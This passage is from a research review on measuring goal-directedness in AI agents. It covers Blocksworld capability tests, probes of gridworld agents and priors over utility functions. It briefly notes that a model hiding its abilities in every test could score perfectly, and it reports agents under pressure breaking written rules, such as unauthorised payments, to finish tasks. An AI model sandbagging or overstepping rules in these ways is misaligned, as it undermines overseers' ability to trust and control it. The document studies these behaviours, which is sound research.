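### Testing the classifiers

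Xu and Rivera first generated 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 4 actions. Every action had a deterministic outcome, and in every state one action left the agent where it was. They solved half of the MDPs for random rewards and gave the other half random policies.

The best clue to whether a policy was optimal was how often it stayed in the same state, which Xu and Rivera call a self-loop. The second-best clue was the number of other states within reach along the policy's path, and the third was how long the policy took to settle into a loop. Optimal policies had fewer self-loops and kept more states within reach. Combining the clues raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and a neural network did no better than a simple logistic classifier.

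These results make sense, because a random policy stays put in about a quarter of the states, whether or not they are worth staying in, while an optimal policy usually moves on to a better state. Xu and Rivera connect the results with earlier findings that optimal policies tend to seek power, meaning that they keep options open. But a guard whose goal is to stay at its post would look like a random policy on the strongest clue, which is staying put.

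The same clues did not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. This is a significant failure because the method relies on sparsity to exclude contrived goals.

Xu and Rivera then tried Taxi, a simple game with 500 states in which a taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger. They trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. To check what the classifiers had learned, they took policies trained on the game's normal reward and changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers' ratings should have changed, but they stayed about the same.

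Xu and Rivera next swapped every action with its neighbour in the game's list, so north became south, east became west and picking up became dropping off. A taxi that drove the wrong way everywhere still got the same rating. They conclude the classifiers were measuring something else, such as how often the taxi stays in one place, and call the Taxi results inconclusive.

Their last test used Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023. They trained some copies to predict every token of worked maths problems and others to predict only one or ten random tokens per text, as a stand-in for sparse reward. They then ran a classifier on the copies' activations, the numbers a network computes internally. On copies trained with a different set of maths problems, it correctly ranked the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained, then the ten-token copies, then the fully trained ones. Its accuracy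 was above 70% for fully trained copies.

This test provides little evidence about goals. On average, the loss on a random token equals the loss over all tokens, so all the copies were learning the same task, some with a noisier signal. The classifier may have detected only how much each copy had learned from each text. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier might be picking up side effects of the training process and describe their results as preliminary.

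### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a measure that combines how hard it is to do as well as the agent with how complicated its goal is. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define the first part as the intelligence of a program relative to a baseline mixture of policies, ξ. Written with utilities, it is

$$g(U)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\left[\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi^*]\,\right]$$

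where π* is the agent's own policy. If one policy in 1,024 from the baseline does at least as well as the agent, then g is 10 bits. This is Yudkowsky's optimisation power with policies in place of outcomes.

The second part is a penalty of K(*U*) bits, the length of the shortest program that computes the utility function *U*. In *PreDCA*, an online explanation of Kosoy's plan for an AI that infers its user's goals, the probability that an agent has utility function *U* is proportional to 2^(g(*U*) − K(*U*)). The best explanation is the utility function with the highest g(*U*) − K(*U*).

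Like Yudkowsky's subtraction for unknown preferences, the penalty keeps a utility function fitted to the exact behaviour from scoring well in simple cases. Suppose a mouse finds the only route to the cheese among 1,024. A utility function for that exact route gains 10 bits but takes about 10 bits to specify, so its net score is about zero. If "reach the cheese" takes only 6 bits to specify, its net score is 4 bits.

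But if the baseline treats all policies as equally likely, the penalty isn't enough. Suppose a mouse turns left 1,000 times in a row, with two options each time. Only one policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ does that, so a utility function that rewards turning left gains 1,000 bits. If specifying that function takes 20 bits, the mouse's net score is 980 bits, even though its behaviour is a mindless habit.

A commenter on *PreDCA* raises this problem for people, arguing that if a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to specify their brain, the best utility function would reward acting exactly like that brain. Another commenter replies that the condition isn't needed, because each further action adds only one symbol to the utility function. That reply seems wrong, because a symbol that picks one of *N* actions takes log₂ *N* bits, which is also what the action adds to g. The two cancel out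 unless a shorter program can produce the behaviour.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for the baseline as well. The chance of drawing the agent's own policy is then at least roughly 2^(−K(π*)), so g can't be much higher than K(π*). The mouse that always turns left has a very simple policy, so its net score falls to about zero. A high score now requires a policy much more complicated than the goal it serves.

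This creates a problem at the other extreme, because a perfect planner can also be simple. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, although it would take far too long to run. The shortest description of perfect play is therefore only slightly longer than the description of the goal, and the net score is small. A commenter on Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) raises this objection to a later version of the measure, arguing that some very agentic programs may score low because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple. As with the interpreter, the obvious remedy is to penalise programs for running time.

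No program can calculate K exactly for every utility function, so Kosoy's measure can only be approximated. One suggestion in the comments on *PreDCA* is that the AI would make increasingly well-informed guesses. The measure is mainly useful for stating precisely what one would like to know.

### What each prior assumes

The four approaches exclude the trivial fit in different ways, and each relies on a choice that the behaviour itself doesn't determine.

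| Measure | Rival explanation | What excludes the trivial fit | Choice that affects the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEG | Uniform guess | A restricted class of utility functions | Target variables |
| Agents and devices | Mixture of mechanisms | Prior weights shared among all goals | Lists of goals and devices |
| Random rewards | Random fixed policy | Few random rewards fit any one contrived policy | Rewards for states or moves, and how sparse |
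| Kosoy's measure | Baseline mixture of policies | Penalty for complicated goals | Baseline and programming language |

Only the agents-and-devices method can show that a goal explains behaviour better than a simple reflex would, because the other methods don't compare goals with explicit mechanisms.

Sparsity is also a poor substitute for simplicity. A reward of +1 on every white square of a chessboard and −1 on every black one is dense but takes only a sentence to describe. A reward on 20 squares scattered over a huge grid is sparse but takes many bits to specify. Xu and Rivera themselves suggest that some measure of compressibility could replace sparsity.

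An observer can at least check how much the choice of prior matters. The triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon had odds of 940 to 1 in favour of being an agent when there were four possible goals. If there were 1,000 equally likely goals, and none of the new ones predicted its path, the odds would fall to about 4 to 1. With more than about 3,800 goals, the odds would favour the device description. For the triangle that took a detour to the blue balloon, the odds would favour the device description only with more than about 390,000 goals.

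## Is a failure due to lack of ability or lack of directedness?

MEG is zero both for a mouse that can't smell the cheese and for one that doesn't want it, and more trials of the same task won't distinguish them. Some definitions of goal-directedness also confuse ability with directedness. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI agents, describes goal-directed behaviour as an ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. By that definition, the mouse that can't smell the cheese is less goal-directed, even if it searches all day.

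To separate ability from directedness, an observer needs to know how well the agent could have done. Everitt and colleagues estimate this by testing the agent's abilities one at a time.

### Comparing an agent with its own best

Capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD) is the share of the performance its abilities allow that an agent achieves, counted from random performance:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}}(c)-R_{\text{random}}}$$

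Each R is an average return, where the return is the total reward in the task. The first term is what the agent actually gets, and R_random is what the uniform policy gets. R_best(c) is what the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities, *c*.

Suppose two agents each have to build the tallest tower they can from two of four blocks, which are 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best tower is 17 cm. Both agents average 16 cm. The weak agent can't do any better because it is bad at measuring blocks. The strong agent can measure well enough to build the best tower every time, but it sometimes builds a shorter one because it hurries.

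| Agent | Random return | Actual return | Best return its abilities allow | GD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 15 cm | 16 cm | 16 cm | 1 |
| Strong | 15 cm | 16 cm | 17 cm | 0.5 |

A score based only on success would rate the two agents equally. GD also excludes chance success by subtracting the random return, and it doesn't depend on the units of reward. A GD above 1 means the observer has underestimated the agent's abilities. The ratio is unreliable for very weak agents. If the best an agent can do is 15.1 cm, a lucky average of 15.2 cm gives it a GD of 2.

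### Estimating abilities in Blocksworld

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in Blocksworld, a simulated world in which a model types commands to measure, pick up and stack blocks. There were three, four or five blocks, each with a random height between 5 and 10 cm. Every measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the models about this noise in the instructions and allowed them unlimited measurements.

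Repeated measurements are worth taking. If a model measures each block once, a 7 cm block will look taller than an 8 cm one about 17% of the time. Averaging four measurements of each block reduces this to 3%, and averaging 16 reduces it to almost zero.

The models had four main tasks, each of which combines several abilities.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
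| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best one |
| Plan and Execute | Choose an arrangement in the same way, then build it | The same three, plus building a specified arrangement |
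| Combined | Measure the blocks, choose an arrangement and build it | All five |

Plan and Execute also includes disruptions. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each status update has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

A simulation then predicts how well the model would do if it used its abilities fully. For Information Gathering, it works as follows:

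1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's runs.
2. Add to each height an error picked at random from those the model made in the separate height test.
3. Choose the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record the true height of the tower they make.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

With blocks of 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm, the errors might make the 8 cm block look like 7.4 cm and the 7 cm block look like 7.5 cm. The simulated model would then choose the 9 and 7 cm blocks and build a 16 cm tower instead of a 17 cm one. For the other tasks, the simulation also uses how many arrangements the model listed, its errors in judging them, and how many blocks it put in the wrong tower. The models did every task and every separate test 30 times for each number of blocks.

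### How the models did

No model was fully goal-directed on Information Gathering or the Combined task, though the two best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came so close that Everitt and colleagues could not be certain they fell short. Several models were fully goal-directed on Cognitive Effort.

The models often fell short because they measured too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built suboptimal towers without taking any more.

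Taking fewer measurements can be sensible, because building the tallest tower doesn't require knowing the exact height of a short block. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of four blocks once, measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each, and built the best possible tower. GD doesn't penalise this, because it depends on the tower and not on the number of measurements. Most models, however, failed to arrange the blocks optimally.

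GD also differed from task performance. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on Plan and Execute but had very high GD, because they built as well in the full task as in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their GD was lower.

The ranking of the models was roughly the same on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task. Some agreement was likely anyway, since the tasks share a setting and most of their subtasks. In a further check, the models had to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell when it reached a certain height, and could then rebuild it or give up. Models with higher GD were generally more willing to rebuild, but the Gemini models, three of the eight, did not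 fit the pattern, so the result is only modest support for this interpretation.

Another possible explanation is that models get worse as a conversation gets longer. To test this, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they did the whole task on their own, so length can't be the full explanation. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash did get worse in some of the long conversations.

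Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on Information Gathering when told to "really go for it", and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did not perform as well as the simulation predicted. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tried ten such messages on five models of about the same age. Telling a model that the task was pointless reliably made its answers shorter and worse, while threats, praise and promises of money had mixed effects. They suggest that some apparent limits on what models can do may be due to too little effort.

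The Blocksworld scores are now mostly of historical interest, because much stronger models have replaced all eight. A commenter in *GDM paper*, an online discussion of the results, points out that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already scored above 95% in 2025, so the test can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. Some later models still gather too little information in other settings. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times between two helpers, one better than the other. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds, often the worse one. The experiment doesn't show whether they lacked ability or directedness.

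### Do the subtasks reveal full ability?

GD compares a model's effort on a large task with its effort on small ones, so it doesn't detect low effort on both. If the strong builder also hurries in the separate measuring test, the simulation may predict a 16 cm tower instead of a 17 cm one, which would raise the builder's GD from 0.5 to 1. A model that deliberately hid its abilities in every test could get a perfect score in the same way.

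Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. They argue that the results support this, because the models fell short on the large ones by more than the length of the conversation could explain. But this shows only that the models tried harder on the small tasks, not that they tried as hard as they could. In one run of the height test, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three measurements and gave an answer 0.2 cm off, though nothing prevented it from taking more. If everything else in the method works, GD is therefore an upper limit on how fully a model uses its abilities.

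One could instead count how many measurements a model takes before stopping, much as psychologists measure how long people continue with a task as the rewards shrink. The median number of measurements in the height test ranked the models in nearly the same order as GD did. However, the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, so a high count does not always indicate persistence. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that small models with search tools rarely base their decision to stop on their own judgement of the evidence. When one of them, Qwen3-8B, was allowed to answer without evidence, it stopped earlier, but indiscriminately. When a source would have started working after three failures, the model answered before getting any real result 55% of the time.

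### Combining abilities is also an ability

A model might be good at every subtask and still not see how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, such as measuring the blocks before comparing arrangements. But on three of the four tasks, all the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how language model agents fail, reports that agents often fail a whole task after getting most of its individual steps right. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that models fail on composite tasks when the logical steps are intermixed. If combining skills is a separate ability, it should be included in *c*. Otherwise, an agent that pursues the goal but can't combine the skills it needs will seem less goal-directed than it is.

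Poor planning doesn't easily explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark that it should measure more. But a model can also be unable to act on what it knows. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma 2 27B had to use a standard formula to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. It worked out the right choice 89% of the time but did not reliably make it. The paper describes such a gap as an inability, but the gap would count as a lack of directedness in a GD score. False beliefs can't explain every such case, since *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that walked into walls it had correctly reported.

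### Supplying the missing ability

If a failure is due to a missing ability, supplying that ability should fix it. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find a required number of items, from 10 to 100, in collections of software files. Finding one item is fairly easy, so the main difficulty is to keep going without losing count. In one setup, GPT-5.4 completed 11 of 36 tasks without help. It completed 17 when a control program stopped it from finishing early, and 25 when the program also tracked what the model had already searched and submitted.

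Stopping early therefore explains some of the failures, but losing track explains more. This was true of all three models tested, and preventing an early finish made little difference for two of them. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, also struggled with long tasks, succeeding on only 3 of 9 that required 100 items. A reminder to use a checklist didn't help.

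Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated ability from willingness in a group task. Ten copies of a model each needed pieces of information that other copies held. A copy lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions were to maximise the group's total revenue. In a second version, a program made all the requests, and in a third, a program answered them all. The table shows output as a percentage of what perfect cooperation would achieve.

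| Model | No automation | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

OpenAI's o3 was good at asking for information and finishing its own tasks, but it often withheld information from others. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled its output, so it was able to share. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was bad at getting what it needed and finishing its tasks.

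Yadav and colleagues also attribute o3-mini's failures to a lack of cooperation, but this is less convincing. The copies of o3-mini answered 95% of requests when they made the requests themselves, and their output fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests for them. Perhaps they couldn't handle so many requests at once, which would be a failure of ability.

### Competing goals

GD measures directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, so an agent can also get a low GD because it is pursuing another goal. Developers train models towards other goals too. Everitt and colleagues note that these may include keeping answers short and finishing promptly, which conflicts with measuring every block many times. They compare this to how people and animals balance a goal against saving energy.

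For example, suppose a model can build a 17 cm tower with 40 measurements or a 16 cm tower with four. If training has made each measurement count as much as losing 0.05 cm of height, the taller tower scores 17 − 2 = 15 and the shorter one 16 − 0.2 = 15.8. Stopping after four measurements is then the better choice by the model's own standards, yet its GD is 0.5. A penalty on measuring would also fit the main Blocksworld result. The height test involves only one block, while the larger tasks involve three to five, so measuring each block as carefully would make the conversation much longer.

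Brevity may also be more of a habit than a goal. *CaRT* (2025), which is about teaching models when to stop gathering information, reports that models trained under strict length limits adapt poorly to unfamiliar tasks. A model with this habit might stop early even when a short answer has no advantage.

Everitt and colleagues argue that measuring how motivated a model is to pursue the goal it was given is just as useful when the model has competing goals. That seems right for a developer who wants to know how fully a model carries out instructions. But low measured goal-directedness doesn't show that the model lacks goals, or that it would be safer to give it more power.

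A higher GD is also not always better. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still needed a second signature. In some runs, the researchers instructed the agent to finish the task and used a program to send it back to work if it stopped early. This raised the median number of tool uses from 22 to 41. It also raised, from 32% to 44%, the share of runs in which agents broke a rule written in an internal document.

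The agents usually knew the rule they broke. They had written it down beforehand in 87 of the 98 violations that Lee and colleagues examined in detail. When the user stated the same rule in the instructions, agents under the same pressure broke it in only 8.5% of runs. If the return counts only completed work, an agent that respects the rule gets a lower GD than an equally able one that breaks it.

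Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a model in which more ability always makes success more likely, but a tendency such as risk aversion has a best range for each task, and too much or too little of it makes success less likely. They measured four tendencies, none of them persistence or goal-directedness, with questions easy enough that ability would hardly matter. Ability and tendencies together predicted success better than either alone. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since published questions for 28 tendencies, including conscientiousness and the need for achievement, but have not yet used them to score any model.

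## What does looking inside the agent add?

An agent can be capable and determined and still fail because it is wrong about the facts, like Levine's drone with its faulty map. An observer who sees only the behaviour can mistake this failure for indifference to the goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore tried to read an agent's map of its surroundings from inside its network, then judged its moves against both that map and the real one.

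Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI that anyone can download. It saw the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and had to reach the goal in as few moves as possible. The grids came in five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from an open room to a maze without loops. Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times on each grid, for 3,000 runs in total.

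### Two opposite effects of difficulty

The main score was accuracy, the share of the model's moves that were on a shortest route to the goal. Averaged over wall densities, it fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Averaged over sizes, it fell from 100% in open rooms to 67% in the densest mazes. The model also became less consistent from run to run.

Difficulty lowers accuracy because the model makes more mistakes. In MEG, difficulty also has the opposite effect, because success is stronger evidence when fewer moves lead to the goal. A rough calculation shows both effects. In an open room, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a random agent is right half the time. Among dense walls, usually only one does. If each move is a separate choice, the single-choice formula gives these scores:

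| Wall density | Right moves out of four | Accuracy | Approximate MEG per move (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (open room) | 2 | 100% | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 84% | 0.78 |
| 1.0 (densest maze) | 1 | 67% | 0.38 |

Being right 84% of the time among dense walls is stronger evidence of a goal than being right every time in an open room. In the densest mazes, the agent makes enough extra mistakes to outweigh this effect, though a perfect agent would score 1.39 there, twice its score in the open room.

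So lower accuracy on harder grids doesn't mean the model is less goal-directed there. Arghal and colleagues don't calculate GD, which would compare the model's accuracy with the accuracy its abilities allow.

### Grids of equal difficulty

High accuracy can come from a habit. Suppose the goal is always below and to the right of the start. An agent that tends to go right and down would do well even if it ignored the goal. If an experimenter swaps the start and the goal, this agent walks the wrong way, while an agent that looks for the goal does as well as before. The swap doesn't change the size of the grid, the number of walls or the length of the shortest route, so a harder task can't explain a drop in accuracy.

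Psychologists use a similar test on animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of moving the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat soon stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence that it had the goal of reaching water and was not just following a habit.

Arghal and colleagues changed each of their 300 grids in four ways. They swapped the start and the goal, reflected the grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, and transposed it, which turns rows into columns. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's accuracy or success rate. They conclude that the model's behaviour depends on the task and not on incidental features of the grids.

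This test checks whether accuracy rises or falls overall, so it can miss habits that leave the average unchanged. For example, a mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time. If an experimenter mirrors every trial, the mouse still gets the cheese half the time, but it now succeeds in exactly the trials it failed before. If the original grids had goals in every direction, the test would miss a habit of going right and down for the same reason. Measuring how much accuracy changes on each grid, whether up or down, would reveal the habit.

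Equal-difficulty tests also can't distinguish a goal from a simple rule that works in every direction, such as "step towards the letter G unless there is a wall in the way". Mazes are a better test, since the rule fails wherever the route requires a detour.

### The distracting key

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model could handle a subgoal. In 100 runs, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time, and 98.7% of its moves were right.

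When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs and made 75% of its wrong moves towards it. The effect is small in absolute terms. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and only about 3% of its moves were wrong, so detours towards the key made up about 2% of all moves.

In a third test, the grid had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. An indifferent agent would pick it up about half the time, but the published results don't include how often the model took the same route when there was no key. The model reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

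Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and sometimes acted on this association instead of following its instructions. The instructions may have contributed, because the published prompt explains how keys work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door.

### Reading a map from activations

Arghal and colleagues used probes to find out how the model represented the grid. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Here, the probe received the coordinates of one square and the activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. It classified the square as a wall, an open space, the agent or the goal. Applying the probe to every square of a new grid gives a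 decoded map.

On 11×11 grids, the decoded map was right for about 75% of squares before the model reasoned about its move and 60% afterwards. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations encode away from the grid's layout and towards the next move. They used a small neural network as the probe to decode these maps. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got fewer than 40% of squares right.

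The maps were blurred. On 15×15 grids, according to a poster by Arghal and colleagues, the probe labelled the true goal square as the goal 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares with that label were the goal. It therefore marked about 12 squares as the goal in a typical grid. When it had to choose the single most likely square, it found the goal 20% of the time and the agent 40%. Its choices were on average less than two steps from the true squares.

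An accuracy of 75% is also less impressive because many squares are easy to guess. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) decoded maps of 5×5 grids from the same model. They found that guessing the most common label for each position, without using activations, was right for 61% of squares.

### Right moves on a wrong map

Suppose the goal is straight ahead, but the model's internal map puts it one column too far right. A step to the right is then a mistake on the real grid but a good move on the map. Arghal and colleagues looked for such cases by calculating the shortest routes on each decoded map, using the most likely squares for the agent and the goal.

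On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The table gives the results for each wall density.

| Wall density | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | No wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
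| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They trained the probe to reproduce the real grid, not to explain the model's mistakes, so the training did not guarantee this result.

However, some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance, and Arghal and colleagues don't estimate how many. In a maze where only one of the four moves is right, a map unrelated to the model's beliefs would make a given wrong move look right about a quarter to a third of the time. The 37% for the densest mazes is not much higher. In nearly open grids, where two moves are usually right, this would happen about half the time, so the 88% is stronger evidence, but the model made few mistakes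 in those grids. If each density accounted for the same number of moves, over 40% of all the model's mistakes were in the densest mazes, where the decoded maps explain the smallest share of mistakes.

The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, with an average accuracy of 87% against 82.5%. If the model believed and acted on the decoded map, we would expect that map to predict its moves better than the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute the result to choosing only one square each for the agent and the goal, which discards the uncertainty in the maps. When they allowed the 3, 5 or 10 most likely squares for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more squares makes more moves count as right, whatever the model believes.

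The reverse comparison points to the same problem. On 15×15 grids, 60% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, and 61% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. The second figure was higher on smaller grids, at 87% for 7×7. The model evidently had information about the grid that the probe missed. The whole grid was in its prompt, and it could use it again while reasoning, after the point at which Arghal and colleagues decoded the map.

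A fairer test would shift the agent and the goal on the real map by random amounts, as large as the probe's typical errors, and measure the share of wrong moves that become right. Only a higher share with the decoded maps would be evidence that they explain the model's mistakes.

### Reading plans

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicted all ten at once, so that it couldn't use its early predictions to guess the later moves. The table shows how often its first few predictions were all correct.

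| Activations from | First move right | First five moves right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning | 41.5% | 7.3% |
| After reasoning | 66.5% | Lower than before reasoning |
| Random guess | 25% | 0.1% |

After the model reasoned, its next move was easier to read from its internal activity, but longer sequences of moves were harder to read. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a rough plan before it reasons and concentrates on the next step afterwards.

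Random guessing is a weak baseline because routes through a grid often continue in the same direction. A decoder that could read only the goal's rough location could do much better than chance by predicting "right, right, right". Arghal and colleagues argue that the decoder was not computing the route on its own, because larger decoders would then have done better, and the largest did not. But they had only 3,000 training runs, which may have been too few for the largest decoder.

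Other evidence also suggests that language models don't plan far ahead in detail. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict the next eight tokens of a model's reasoning from its activations and found that accuracy generally declined for tokens further ahead.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word and to prepare for it. They argue that predicting a future output from activations is not enough, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict but has no need to plan. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" over "a" before it can write "accountant". In Qwen-3 models, turning off the features that represented "accountant" made "an" less likely, and boosting them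 made it more likely. Only the models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently chose the right article. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues used a method called patching. They moved the agent or the goal in a 7×7 grid so that a different move became correct, then copied activations from the run on the altered grid into the run on the original grid.

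Copying the activations of a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did change it, but according to the main text, only at the tokens that describe the grid and at the token just before the answer. The success at the grid tokens is not surprising, because replacing everything the network has computed about the grid's text is much like giving it a different grid. According to the main text, then, changing the activations just before reasoning, which the maps came from, made no difference, but the appendix reports that copying all layers always worked.

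Arghal and colleagues suggest that the relevant information is spread across many layers, so changing one layer is not enough. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the model acts on the map the probe decodes.

Other experiments show that what a probe can read from a model can differ from what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split a probe that reads truthfulness from the model Gemma-2-9B into many smaller features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer reversed 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found parts of an image-recognition network where changing the activations changed how many objects the network counted,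 although probes could read little about the count there.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, provide much stronger evidence that an agent uses its plan. They studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square, they used probes to decode from the network's activations the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network must have computed something about its future moves. The decoded plans also improved when the agent had extra time before moving.

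Bush and colleagues then altered the agent's plans. In levels designed with a short and a long route, they added the probe's directions to the activations so that the plan followed the long route. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when they added random directions of the same size. Changing the planned route of a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, but still much more often than random changes did. The gridworld study did not include this step, although a small network trained on one game is probably easier to steer than a language model.

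### Wrong moves on a right map

Luo and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-OSS-20B. In their 5×5 grids, the model saw only the squares next to it, and its prompt listed everything it had seen so far. A linear probe decoded 96% of the squares correctly. Another linear probe decoded how far the model would be from the goal after each possible move, given what the model had seen.

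The model chose a suboptimal move in about 38% of the situations examined. In nearly all of these cases, the probe ranked the best move first. Mistaken beliefs about the grid can't explain these errors, because the activations contained enough information to choose correctly.

The two results may be compatible, since the grids differed in size and in how much the model could see. But they also suggest another reading of the 58%, in which some of the moves that seemed to follow from a wrong map may have been mistakes the model made with an accurate map that the probe decoded badly.

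Pushing the activations along the distance probe's direction had little effect on the model's choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with a direction they learned by changing a free square into a wall and recording how the activations changed. Steering the model this way raised its success rate on 100 test grids from 58% to 64%. For a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, success rose from 14% to 30%.

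Luo and colleagues describe the problem as the model failing to use information it has. The cause could be an inability or a lack of goal-directedness, as with Gemma 2 27B, which often worked out the right choice but didn't make it. The improvement from steering shows only that the right kind of intervention can partly correct the failure.

### One model in one setting

Arghal and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B at its lowest reasoning effort because otherwise it often didn't finish reasoning about large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens. Some of its mistakes in mazes may therefore come from thinking too briefly. They had also planned to use partly hidden grids, but dropped them because they couldn't tell inability from a lack of goal-directedness. The model kept retracing its steps and entering known dead ends, and so did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model at the time.

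Other models may not represent a grid in the same way. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on different navigation tasks and found two fundamentally different internal algorithms. A copy that learned from random walks developed a map-like representation of space, but other models that navigate well may not have such a map to decode.

### Beliefs are easier to read than goals

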